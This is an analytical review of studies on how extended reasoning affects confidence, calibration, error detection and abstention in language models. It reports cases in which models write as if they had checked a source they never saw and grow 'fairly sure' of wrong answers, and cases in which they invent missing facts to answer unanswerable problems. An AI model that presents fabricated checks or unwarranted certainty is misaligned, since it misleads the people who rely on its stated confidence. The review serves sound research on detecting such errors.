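Longer reasoning seems to do the most harm on factual questions. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on such questions without access to search. For most of them, more reasoning did little to improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, used over eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but was about as accurate.

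Zhao and colleagues explain this with what they call arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday, which nobody can work out from general knowledge. If a model's parameters hold no information about the birthday, more computation with the same parameters cannot create any. Reasoning may still help the model retrieve information it does hold, and the researchers note that some reasoning can be better than none. But once the model has retrieved what it can, any further rise in its confidence is unrelated to whether its answer is right.

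They did not ask the models for confidence ratings, but one example from the open model gpt-oss-20b shows how such a rise can happen. The question is when a researcher received an honour from an AI society. With little reasoning, the model considers a few possibilities and abstains. With more, it first writes "maybe in 2005", then writes as if it could check the person's CV, and eventually writes that it is "fairly sure" of an answer that is wrong. It had made up the text between the guess and the final answer, and had received no new evidence.

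Zhao and colleagues also recorded where gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers first appeared in its traces. On SimpleQA, this was 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort, which they describe as earlier. However, the model's traces were more than eight times as long at high effort. If the traces behind wrong answers grew by the same factor, the answer first appeared about three times as many tokens into the trace at high effort, and the text after it was about twelve times as long. The model went over its answer in that later text, often repeating it.

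### How a conclusion makes its own answer look certain

Repetition of this kind can raise token-probability confidence directly, because a language model chooses each token based on all the text before it, including its own. In one example from *The Cost of Reasoning*, a model answers "3 inches" to a question about an image when the correct answer is 2. As the trace settles on 3, the probability of that answer climbs, and it ends up higher than when the model answers without reasoning. By the final answer, the model has already written that the answer is 3, so "3" is the obvious next token. The probability shows that the answer follows from the trace, whether or not the trace is right.

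This is self-conditioning, which *The Cost of Reasoning* calls "implicit answer conditioning". A little probability theory shows where the model's uncertainty goes. The overall chance that a model gives a certain answer is an average over all the traces it might write:

P(answer | question) = sum over traces of P(trace | question) × P(answer | question, trace)

Suppose 60% of the possible traces conclude that the answer is 3 and 40% conclude that it is 2. Once a trace has stated its conclusion, the model gives that answer a probability close to 1. It will therefore answer "3" with near certainty in 60% of runs and "2" with near certainty in 40%. The model is as uncertain as before, but the uncertainty is now in which trace it writes, and the token probabilities from a single run do not show this. Running the model many times and counting how often the answers agree does reveal it.

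The researchers produced an extreme version with 200 visual mathematics problems. They had Qwen3-VL-8B reason and answer several times in the same conversation, with all its earlier reasoning and answers still in view. In the first round, the answers' log-probabilities were clearly below zero, so other answers still had some chance. From the second round on, they were close to zero, which means the probabilities were close to 1. The researchers say the model had become more likely to repeat itself, but not more accurate. Anyone who asks a model to answer again in the same chat and takes the higher probability as a sign that it has checked its work would be misled.

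Ordinary traces show a weaker form of this. *The Cost of Reasoning* found that, across its models and tasks, the more often a trace mentioned the final answer, the higher the probability the model assigned to it, even among wrong answers. Longer traces went with lower confidence, as expected if models write more on harder questions, so length doesn't explain this effect.

When reasoning raises confidence in both right and wrong answers, their probabilities crowd together near 1 because they cannot go any higher. Small differences, such as how many times the trace repeats the answer, can then determine which answers rank higher. If reasoning instead raised every answer's confidence by the same amount, right answers would still rank above wrong ones as often as before.

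This problem affects verbal confidence less. After a model writes "the answer is 3", it is very likely to give "3" as its answer, but it isn't similarly likely to give "95%" as its confidence. When the researchers asked the models whether they were confident in their answers, the probability of "yes" was almost unrelated to how often the trace had mentioned the answer, and it did not rise systematically with reasoning.

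A model's confidence might still depend on how consistently its trace supports one answer. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes that a model commits to an early guess and then writes text in its favour, so its stated confidence rises while its chance of being right stays the same. The gpt-oss-20b trace looks like a case of this, but the paper's experiment offers little support. On its 47 trick questions, the ECE of the small model Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning. The paper also reports that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every reasoning budget, which is impossible with an ECE of 0.015 because ECE can't be smaller than that gap.

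### Irrelevant text around the problem

A model's confidence can also rise when it reasons less. *Reasoning Shift* placed problems after a long passage of Shakespeare, alongside a second problem to solve in the same message, or after an unrelated exchange. The models wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens than they did for the same problems alone. The Shakespeare did not seem to confuse the models, whose reasoning contained at most a brief remark that it was irrelevant.

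With Shakespeare added to the prompt, Qwen3-32B reasoned less, and most of the reasoning it left out was checking. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, its reasoning was 12.4% shorter before its first candidate answer and 36.1% shorter after it. The researchers also removed the last 64 tokens of nearly finished traces and had the model continue them. With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in the prompt, the model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 46% of cases, compared with 21% when the prompt contained only the problem. It also wrote "wait" about half as often.

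To test confidence, they cut the traces in the same way and had the model rate its solution so far. The table shows how often the model gave the highest possible rating.

| How the model wrote the trace | Rated with the problem alone | Rated with 128 tokens of Shakespeare | Rated with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the problem alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% |
| With Shakespeare before the problem | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% |

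Each row covers one set of traces, so differences in the reasoning can't explain why the ratings rise from left to right. Within each column, where the rating conditions were the same, the model gave top ratings less often to the traces it had written with Shakespeare in the prompt. This difference is smaller, and it may have been a sensible response, because those traces contained less checking. But a model working in a long conversation both writes and rates its trace there, so its share of top ratings would rise from 62.0% to 85.4% even though it had checked its work less.

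The experiment does not show that the higher ratings are less accurate. MATH-500 is easy for current models, so top ratings may often be deserved. But on harder olympiad problems, the Shakespeare lowered accuracy for all five models tested. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. If confidence also rises on those problems, it will be rising while accuracy falls.

### Problems with several solutions

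In tasks that ask for every solution to a problem, longer reasoning has been associated with lower and more accurate confidence. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from two such tasks. One is to find every timetable without clashes between courses, teachers and rooms. The other is to find every subset of a list of numbers that adds up to a target. For example, there are five ways to make 62 from the numbers 8, 14, 16, 18, 22, 25, 38, 40, 45 and 48, including 14 + 48 and 8 + 16 + 38.

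They compared three models that reason briefly when prompted (Qwen3-8B with thinking off, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini) with three that reason at length (Qwen3-8B with thinking on, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini). Each model listed its solutions, then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 100. They compared this rating with recall, the share of all the correct solutions that the model had found. On the timetables, every short-reasoning model had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 78%. Long reasoning lowered the ECE by at least 18%, and o4-mini's was below 10%. As the problems got harder, the long-reasoning models lowered their confidence ratings, but the short-reasoning ones kept giving high ratings while their recall fell.

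Two of the three pairs consist of different models, so differences in training could explain some of this. To avoid that problem, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they stopped the long-reasoning models after a set number of rounds of reflection and collected an answer and a confidence rating. With more rounds, the models found more of the solutions and became less confident.

It makes sense that reasoning has this effect here, because finding a fourth solution after listing three shows that the list was incomplete and that there may be a fifth. Going over a half-remembered date gives a model no comparable information.

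The very high ECEs could be misleading, because the models may have interpreted the question differently from the researchers. The prompt asked for confidence "in the proposed answer", without saying that a correct but incomplete list would count as mostly wrong. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B found 21% of the solutions to the number problems and had an ECE of 68%. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 90%. That is far above the share of solutions it found, but close to the share of its listed solutions that were correct, which was 86%.

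### Why the results differ

The results depend on the task and on how researchers measure confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* tested the same four models on four tasks, with and without a prompt to reason first. It measured confidence in three ways: the token probability of the answer, the probability of "yes" when the model was asked if it was confident, and agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that matched the most common one. The table counts the models whose ECE improved when they reasoned.

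| Task | Token probability | Self-reported confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual mathematics | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Expert-level questions about images | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Identifying cat and dog breeds | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| General-knowledge questions about images | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

With reasoning, every model's self-reported confidence became better calibrated on the two tasks that need the most working out and worse calibrated on the general-knowledge questions. Mei and colleagues found the same split between GPQA and SimpleQA. The simplest explanation is again that reasoning changed the models' accuracy. In 13 of the 16 combinations of model and task, calibration improved when accuracy rose and worsened when it fell. The models may also have judged their answers differently, because the reasoning prompt told them to think before saying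 whether they were confident.

Higher accuracy cannot correct the calibration of token probabilities in the same way. In visual mathematics, reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy from 70.9% to 80.8%, but the ECE of its token probabilities still rose slightly, from 0.174 to 0.182. For InternVL3-9B, whose accuracy hardly changed, the ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200. Agreement became better calibrated in all 16 cases. We would expect this from the formula for self-conditioning, because agreement compares separate traces instead of relying on one.

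Whether more reasoning appears to help or hurt also depends on what is compared. A reasoning model can state more accurate confidence than its non-reasoning counterpart, as Yoon and colleagues found, and still become overconfident when it thinks for longer about a fact it does not know. Studies also differ in how much reasoning they start from. Even the lowest setting in Mei and colleagues' experiment included some reasoning, so the experiment could not show the kind of gain that Podolak and Verma saw when they started from none.

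## What in a trace separates right answers from wrong ones?

Wrong answers tend to follow longer traces with less certain next-word predictions. The model's internal activations also differ between right and wrong answers. A simple program can use any of these signals to predict errors, usually better than chance, without further prompting the model. It is harder to show that the signals detect a failed attempt rather than a hard question, because a hard question can produce both a long, uncertain trace and a wrong answer.

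### Trace length

The simplest way to predict errors is to count the tokens in the trace. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) ran three open reasoning models on four benchmarks that cover factual questions, olympiad mathematics and graduate-level subjects. Depending on the benchmark, the median trace behind a wrong answer was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median trace behind a right one. Treating shorter traces as more confident gave an average AUROC of 0.69. Asking the models whether their answers were true, without showing them the traces, gave an AUROC of only 0.57.

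Althoubi found that length was a much stronger signal in mathematics. Across eight models, counting Qwen3 with reasoning on and off separately, length had an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929 on MATH-500. On four other benchmarks, the AUROC was lower by 0.079 to 0.220, depending on the model. Because counting tokens involves no training, the drop means that length tracks errors less closely on those benchmarks, not that a trained tool failed on unfamiliar material.

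Two of the four are multiple-choice tests, which limit how well any signal can do because some right answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share K of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance c of guessing right. Its accuracy a is then:

a = K + (1 − K) × c, so K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

A perfect signal would rank every answer the model knew above every wrong answer. But it could not distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so it would rank lucky guesses above wrong answers only half the time:

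highest possible AUROC = K/a + ½ × (1 − K) × c/a

Althoubi applies this to Gemma-3-12B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option questions. The model's accuracy was 38.6%, so it knew about 18% of the answers, and 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses. No signal could therefore have had an AUROC above 0.735.

Longer traces sometimes go with slightly better answers. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), most models scored slightly higher when they reasoned for longer. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 0.50 on the shortest quarter of its traces and 0.58 on the longest quarter. The correlations were weak, below 0.2, and statistically significant for only two models.

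### Does reasoning training create the length signal?

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* that reasoning training "fundamentally alters" the relationship between trace length and accuracy. According to Althoubi's summary of their results, trace length separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.79 in reasoning models, but only 0.56 to 0.60 in base models.

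Althoubi predicted that reasoning models would show the stronger length signal, but they did not. On MATH-500, the mean AUROC was 0.872 for the four reasoning models and 0.878 for the four non-reasoning ones. Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training, scored highest. Althoubi's explanation is that Devic and colleagues used knowledge and multiple-choice questions, on which response length varies little, whereas solutions to open-ended mathematics problems get longer as the problems get harder.

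That is plausible, but Althoubi's data can't confirm it. All three open-ended benchmarks are mathematics, so the difference could come from the subject rather than the format. Two of the four "non-reasoning models" are also Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off, whose weights have been through reasoning training. The Gemma result shows that length can be a strong signal without such training, at least in mathematics. Reasoning training may still create the signal on questions that an ordinary model answers in a sentence or two, whether the answer is right or wrong.

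### How confidence changes along the trace

As a model writes, it gives a probability to every possible next token. Researchers can record these probabilities and look for patterns that precede a wrong answer. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, built a small neural network, NeuralConf, that does this without seeing the question, the text of the trace or the answer. Its only input is one number per token, computed from the 20 likeliest candidates:

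confidence = −(1/20) × sum of log P(candidate)

The number is higher when the model is more certain. When one candidate has nearly all the probability, the others have very little, and their negative logarithms are large. With two candidates, for example, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31.

The researchers took 1,200 questions from each of three benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH, and the science and mathematics parts of MMLU) and sampled 128 traces per question from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They trained NeuralConf on traces labelled right or wrong and tested it on new questions. It separated right traces from wrong ones better than a plain average of the same confidence values, whatever length of text the two methods used. On ReClor, which has logical reading questions with tempting wrong options, both methods were only modestly better than chance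 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but NeuralConf did much better with a 7-billion-parameter one.

The end of the trace was the most informative. When Liu and colleagues gave NeuralConf only 64 tokens of a trace at a time, it generally did better with tokens nearer the end. One likely reason is that the label depends on the final answer, and early in a trace the model can still abandon a bad approach or spoil a good one. Low confidence near the end may mean the model never found a convincing solution.

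*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes each trace in 30 numbers. It measures three kinds of uncertainty at each point, both about the next token and about the eventual answer, which gives six curves. For each curve, it records the average level in the early, middle and late parts, the slope, and how closely the curve follows a straight line. A simple classifier then uses these numbers to predict whether the answer is right.

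On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, its AUROC ranged from 0.727 to 0.807 across five small models. On ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, it ranged from 0.519, which is close to guessing, to 0.799. Uncertainty was generally higher in wrong traces and fell less steeply as they went on. The paper's abstract and detailed results both report this difference in slope, but its discussion section reports the opposite.

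The classifier's AUROC on GSM8K was as high as 0.801 using only the first 300 tokens. This may still be consistent with the finding that the end matters most, because a short solution to a school problem may be nearly finished after 300 tokens. Early uncertainty could also reflect a hard question.

Scores based on token uncertainty can change when irrelevant text is added to the reasoning, even if the answer stays the same. Braun and colleagues took short factual questions that the model Gemma 4 could answer, such as the colour of snow, and filled its reasoning with counting (1, 2, 3 and so on) for up to 20,000 tokens. They kept only cases where the model's answer didn't change. Scores that add up uncertainty over the tokens rose with every number. Scores that average it fell towards the low uncertainty of the counting, which made the model look more confident.

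### What the activations reveal

To label the training data for their probes, Zhang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash find the intermediate answer in each piece of a trace and mark it right or wrong. The probes used only activations from the model's last layer. They had at most one hidden layer, and many of the best had none, so a weighted sum of the activations was often enough to predict whether an answer was right.

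The researchers trained each probe on traces from up to 1,000 questions and tested it on other questions. They also tested probes on datasets not used to train them. The table gives the AUROC for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. AIME is a mathematics competition, and KnowLogic is a set of logic questions.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
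| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, but probes trained on either one did poorly on logic problems. Calibration transferred less well. On AIME, a probe trained on AIME had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10, while probes trained on the other datasets had ECEs of 0.25 to 0.31. The AIME results are rough because the test set had only 30 questions.

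Braun and colleagues found larger drops when they trained several kinds of probe on one benchmark and tested them on others. Averaged over benchmarks, their linear and neural-network probes had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.82 on the benchmark they were trained on and 0.60 to 0.69 on the others. The AUROC of a simpler probe, which used only the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers, fell by at most about 0.04.

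A probe can predict whether an answer is right before the model has written it. Zhang and colleagues tested such predictions at different points in the text leading up to each intermediate answer. The predictions improved sharply over the first tenth of the text, changed little through the middle, and improved again over the last tenth. The late improvement fits the NeuralConf results, but the early one suggests that some information about whether the answer will be right is present almost from the start.

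The 24% saving in tokens from letting the probe stop the reasoning came from R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH. The model stopped at the first intermediate answer that the probe rated more than 85% likely to be right. It got 88.2% of the problems right, compared with 88.6% when it reasoned to the end. With a threshold of 90%, accuracy matched that of full reasoning and the saving was 19%. When the model instead stopped after a fixed number of intermediate answers, using about the same number of tokens, its accuracy was roughly 82.5%, compared with 87.4% with the probe.

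Braun and colleagues built a score from activations without using labels for which answers were right or wrong. They took published lists of words that express doubt or certainty, and found the directions in the model's activations that correspond to each. Their score, U-Lens, measures how far the activations at the end of the trace point towards doubt, and multiplies this by the model's average uncertainty about the next token. It predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.71. In their examples, adding one of the doubt directions to the activations also made the model hesitate.

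### What cut-off traces reveal

Longer traces could help a model by giving it more text to process, whatever the text contains. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, tested this with five open models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Like Yoon and colleagues, they cut each trace at every tenth of its length and made the model answer immediately, in this case with a single letter. They recorded the probability of each option.

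Accuracy on GPQA Diamond ranged across the models from 30.8% to 42.3% with no trace and from 49.0% to 73.1% with the full trace. It rose fastest over the last 40% of the trace. For comparison, the researchers replaced the partial traces with other text of the same length. The table shows how much accuracy with the longest version of each text differed from accuracy with no trace, across models and benchmarks.

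| Text given to the model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Its own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Its own trace with the tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace for a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

The gain therefore comes from the trace's content about the question, and depends mostly on word order. The shuffled traces may have helped because an option that appears repeatedly in a trace still does after the words are shuffled.

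Text that helps a model answer doesn't necessarily help identify its mistakes. As the models were given more of their traces, they assigned a higher probability to their eventual answers, whether right or wrong. The gap between their confidence in right and wrong answers stayed about the same on GPQA Diamond and shrank for most models on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA Diamond, 7% to 11% of answers were right with no trace but wrong with the full one.

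A trace that misleads one model can mislead others. Ballon and colleagues took partial traces that had led one model to a wrong answer and gave them to another, usually stronger, model. On GPQA Diamond, when the second model saw 80% of the trace and had to answer immediately, it repeated the same wrong answer 50% to 66% of the time. When it could continue reasoning first, the rate fell to between 30% and 57%.

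Words that express doubt, such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps", seem to be a weak sign of error once trace length is taken into account. Althoubi counted such words in Qwen3-8B's traces on MATH-500, and the count had an AUROC of 0.807. But longer traces contain more of every common word, and after a statistical adjustment for length, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Braun and colleagues compared traces of similar length and found AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.59 for counts of doubt words.

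Other results suggest that wording does carry some information about whether an answer is right. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) analyzed reasoning models' traces on visual puzzles and relational reasoning problems. After adjusting for length, model and question, Wang found that failed traces contained more hedging on the puzzles and more repetition on the relational problems. *SELFDOUBT* proposes a more specific measure, which weighs expressions of doubt against signs that the model checked its work. Doubt should be less worrying if the model goes on to resolve it.

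### A hard question or a failed attempt?

A signal can have a high AUROC across a set of questions without helping to separate right from wrong attempts at the same question. Suppose a model answers 50 easy questions, gets 45 right, and always writes 1,000 tokens. It then answers 50 hard questions, gets 15 right, and always writes 5,000 tokens. Pairing each of the 60 right answers with each of the 40 wrong ones gives 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the shorter trace in 1,575 pairs, the same length in 750, and the longer trace in 75, so length has an AUROC of 0.81, counting ties as half. But if the model tried one of the hard questions ten times, all ten traces would be the same length, so we could not use length to tell which attempts had succeeded.

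A signal that reflects only a question's difficulty is still useful for deciding when to abstain, but in principle the question alone could provide it. The most direct way to test whether a trace contains more information than that is to compare the same model's right and wrong attempts at the same question. If a signal reflects only difficulty, its AUROC in this comparison will be 0.5.

Wang came close to this by comparing different models' attempts at the same question. Each question has its own baseline, so a question that produces long traces from every model cannot create a link between length and failure. Successful traces were still shorter than failed ones on the visual puzzles, and about a quarter shorter on a set of intuitive reasoning questions. On the relational problems, the direction of the difference depended on whether Wang analyzed the models alone or together with human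 data, and each model had made only five to eight errors.

These results suggest that length reflects more than a question's general difficulty. But Wang had only one attempt per model at each question, and a question can be hard for one model and easy for another. A model that lacks the necessary knowledge may write a long trace and fail on every attempt. Devic and colleagues also report that length still predicts whether an answer is right after they adjust for difficulty. They attribute part of this relationship to "forking" tokens, points in the trace where the model is very unsure what to write next.

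### Repeated attempts at one question

Voting can indirectly test whether a signal, such as length or token confidence, helps separate right answers from wrong ones or reflects only the difficulty of the question. In a majority vote, the model answers a question several times and the most common answer wins. A weighted vote uses the signal to give some attempts more influence. If the signal reflects only difficulty, all attempts at a question get about the same weight, and the weighted vote rarely picks a different answer from the majority vote.

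Althoubi compared seven weighted voting methods with a plain majority vote, using eight attempts at each problem, across eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark was significantly better than majority voting. The weighted and majority votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. The signals used to weight the votes may therefore have contained a little information about individual attempts, but not enough to be useful here.

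Liu and colleagues weighted 128 attempts at each question by NeuralConf's scores. Accuracy rose from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 94.9% on MATH, and from 81.7% to 82.4% on MMLU. Each test set had 300 questions, so the gains were about two, one and two questions, respectively.

However, a signal could separate right attempts from wrong ones quite well and still hardly affect the results of voting, because weighting can only change close votes. If 100 of 128 attempts are right, almost any sensible weighting gives the right answer, and if none are right, no weighting can. With Qwen3's reasoning on, fewer than half of the attempts were right on an average of only 13.6% of Althoubi's problems, so there was little to improve.

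Reasoning models also tend to repeat the same mistake. Althoubi calculated that two randomly chosen wrong answers from Qwen3-8B to the same MATH-500 problem had a 51% chance of matching with reasoning on and a 38% chance with it off. If a model makes the same mistake on every attempt, a tool has no correct attempts for comparison and would have to recognize the mistake from the wrong attempts alone.

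Zhang and colleagues' early-stopping experiment also involves several answers to one question, because a single trace can contain both right and wrong intermediate answers. Ideally, the probe would detect when the answer changes from wrong to right and stop the model there. But a probe that detected only how hard the question is would also save tokens, by stopping early on easy questions and letting the model continue on hard ones. The probe's advantage over stopping after a fixed number of answers therefore doesn't show whether the probe detects correctness or only difficulty.

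### Comparing traces of similar length

Braun and colleagues tested whether the signals could still separate right answers from wrong ones among answers of similar length. They sorted each model's answers on each benchmark into ten groups by length, calculated each signal's AUROC within each group, and averaged the results. The table shows these averages for some of the signals, averaged again over the three models and four benchmarks.

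| Signal | AUROC over all traces | AUROC among traces of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average uncertainty about the next token | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Average token confidence, as in NeuralConf's input | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Change in token probabilities when noise is added to the model (TokUR) | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Agreement in meaning among ten sampled answers | 0.68 | 0.66 |
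| Probability of "true" when the model judges its answer | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| U-Lens | 0.71 | 0.69 |

When the traces compared have similar lengths, length necessarily loses nearly all its value for telling right answers from wrong ones. TokUR, the best existing method before this adjustment, loses about half its advantage over guessing. The simple averages of token uncertainty and confidence barely change, so they are not just indirect measures of length.

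Matching traces by length doesn't match them by difficulty, though. An easy question that the model struggled with and a hard question that went smoothly can both produce 5,000 tokens. A signal that detects hard questions from their vocabulary or unfamiliar subject matter could therefore still predict wrong answers among traces of similar length. Matching by length can also remove useful information, because if a model writes more after taking a wrong turn, the extra length is a sign of that failure.

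None of these studies reports an AUROC for separating one model's right attempts from its wrong attempts at the same question, although the data to calculate it exist. Althoubi's supplementary material includes 74,944 answers, with eight attempts at each problem, along with each answer's grade, length and confidence signals.

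## Does doubt in the trace lead the model to abstain?

Doubt in the trace does not reliably lead the model to abstain. Reasoning models often write that a question is missing something and then give a definite answer. But their traces also contain doubt about many questions they can answer, so a model that abstained whenever doubt appeared would abstain too often.

A model can have two good reasons to abstain. One is that the question has no answer, or doesn't give enough information for one. If an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, nobody can answer without knowing the dog's weight. The other is that the question has an answer but the model has probably got it wrong, as it might with a birthday it only half remembers. In principle, the model could recognize an unanswerable question from the question alone, because it is unanswerable on every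 attempt. The risk of a mistake depends on the answer the model reached, and the trace may show how uncertain that answer is.

### Questions with no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some are about things nobody knows, rest on a false premise, or depend on personal opinion. Others are about events after the model's training or leave out essential information. The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in existing problems. The benchmark also includes answerable questions, to identify models that abstain too often.

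A response counted as abstention if it declined to answer, asked for clarification, or pointed out what was wrong with the question. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, classified the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The main measure was recall, which is how often the tested model abstained when it should have.

To test the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from.

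| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78% | 66% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B, made from it | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-32B Instruct | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1-32B, made from it | 80% | 43% |

Both reasoning models were more accurate, but their recall was lower by 20 and 28 percentage points. Kirichenko and colleagues report the average of these as a 24% drop. Recall also fell on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training helps most. The models often made up the missing information and used it to solve the problem.

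The researchers suspect that rewarding models for correct answers during training teaches them to always answer. They found some support in Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Recall fell after the final stage, which rewarded answers that a program had checked were correct, but only from 53% to 51% in the smaller model and from 67% to 66% in the larger one. These drops are far smaller than the one in the table. OpenAI's o1 is also a reasoning model and had a recall of 66%, so not all reasoning models abstain poorly.

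Part of the drop may come from how the researchers ran the models. They stopped the reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and made the models answer. For s1.1, they also added the words "Final Answer:" after the trace, which may have encouraged it to answer. But when they raised the limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, s1.1 became more accurate on answerable questions, while its recall got worse on one set of mathematics problems and did not improve on another. For o1, recall was slightly lower at the highest reasoning setting than at the lowest on all three datasets tested, though the middle setting was clearly the best on graduate-level science questions.

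### Doubt about answerable questions

In the main results, the judge read only the final response. When Kirichenko and colleagues also gave it the traces, it counted more abstentions on unanswerable questions, because the traces contained doubts that the final responses left out. This is the study's best evidence that models express doubt in the trace and then answer anyway.

But reading the traces also lowered the judge's precision, meaning that a smaller share of the abstentions it counted were on unanswerable questions. The judge now found doubt in traces for questions the model should have answered. The problem was worst for models such as s1.1, whose training encourages them to write "Wait" and criticize their own work at length.

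Suppose, using invented counts, that a model gets 50 unanswerable and 50 answerable questions. In its final responses, it abstains on 23 of the unanswerable questions and one of the answerable ones, for a recall of 46% and a precision of 96%. In its traces, it expresses doubt about 38 of the unanswerable questions and 14 of the answerable ones. If it abstained whenever it expressed doubt in its trace, recall would rise to 76%, but precision would fall to 73%, and it would decline more than a quarter of the questions it should answer.

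The judge's prompt also included the correct label for whether the model should abstain, as a reference. If the label affected the judge's verdicts, it probably made precision look better than it was, so the doubts the judge still found about answerable questions must have been fairly conspicuous.

A model is therefore right to override some of the doubt in its traces. "Wait, let me check that" is routine, but "the problem never gives the dog's weight" is a reason to abstain. A measure that counts both as doubt cannot show how often a model ignores a reason to abstain. Words such as "maybe" are only weakly linked to wrong answers once trace length is taken into account, which also suggests that a model need not abstain every time it expresses doubt.

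### Recognizing the flaw and carrying on

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked for the more specific kind of doubt. They gave five open reasoning models mathematics problems that other researchers had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a key fact or adding an impossible condition. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" and give a reason if a problem lacked information. The models did so on only 17% to 54% of the 284 unanswerable problems in the test set.

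The models failed in two ways. Sometimes they made up the missing information and gave a definite answer. More commonly, they kept repeating the same reasoning until they ran out of tokens, often after noting that something was missing. R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 16.9% of the problems, made up an answer to 27.8%, and never finished on 55.3%. Unfinished traces also accounted for about two-thirds of the failures in the two other models with published figures. So the paper's title, which describes the models as answering the unanswerable, fits only a minority of their failures.

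To find out whether the models had recognized the flaw, Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed traces at each "wait" or paragraph break. They asked the models for an immediate answer and, separately, for an explanation of why the problem was unanswerable. In more than half of the traces that never finished, the models could answer "I don't know" when interrupted, and they often gave the correct explanation too.

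This overstates how much the models had worked out for themselves. Interrupting a long trace many times gives the model many chances to say "I don't know". Asking it to explain why a problem is unanswerable reveals that the problem is unanswerable, so the model only has to find the reason. The models also answered "I don't know" less often, and with lower token-probability confidence, in failed traces than in successful ones. Some failures may therefore reflect weaker recognition of the flaw, not just inaction after recognizing it.

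The researchers also trained probes on the models' activations to tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and by the end their accuracy was above 80% for most models, compared with 50% for guessing. The activations therefore contained information about whether a problem was answerable.

Their remedy has two stages. At the end of each stretch of reasoning, a probe estimates the chance that the problem is unanswerable. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system inserts a warning into the trace that the problem may lack information, with an instruction to stop and output "I don't know" if the reasoning depends on anything missing. It also cuts the reasoning short. The table compares this with the unaided model and with Dynasor-CoT, a method that stops the reasoning when the model gives the same intermediate answer three times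 in a row.

| Model | Abstention, unaided | Abstention, Dynasor-CoT | Abstention, two-stage method | Accuracy on answerable problems, unaided → two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 35.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 56.3% | 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 51.2% | 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 65.6% | 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
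| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 66.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

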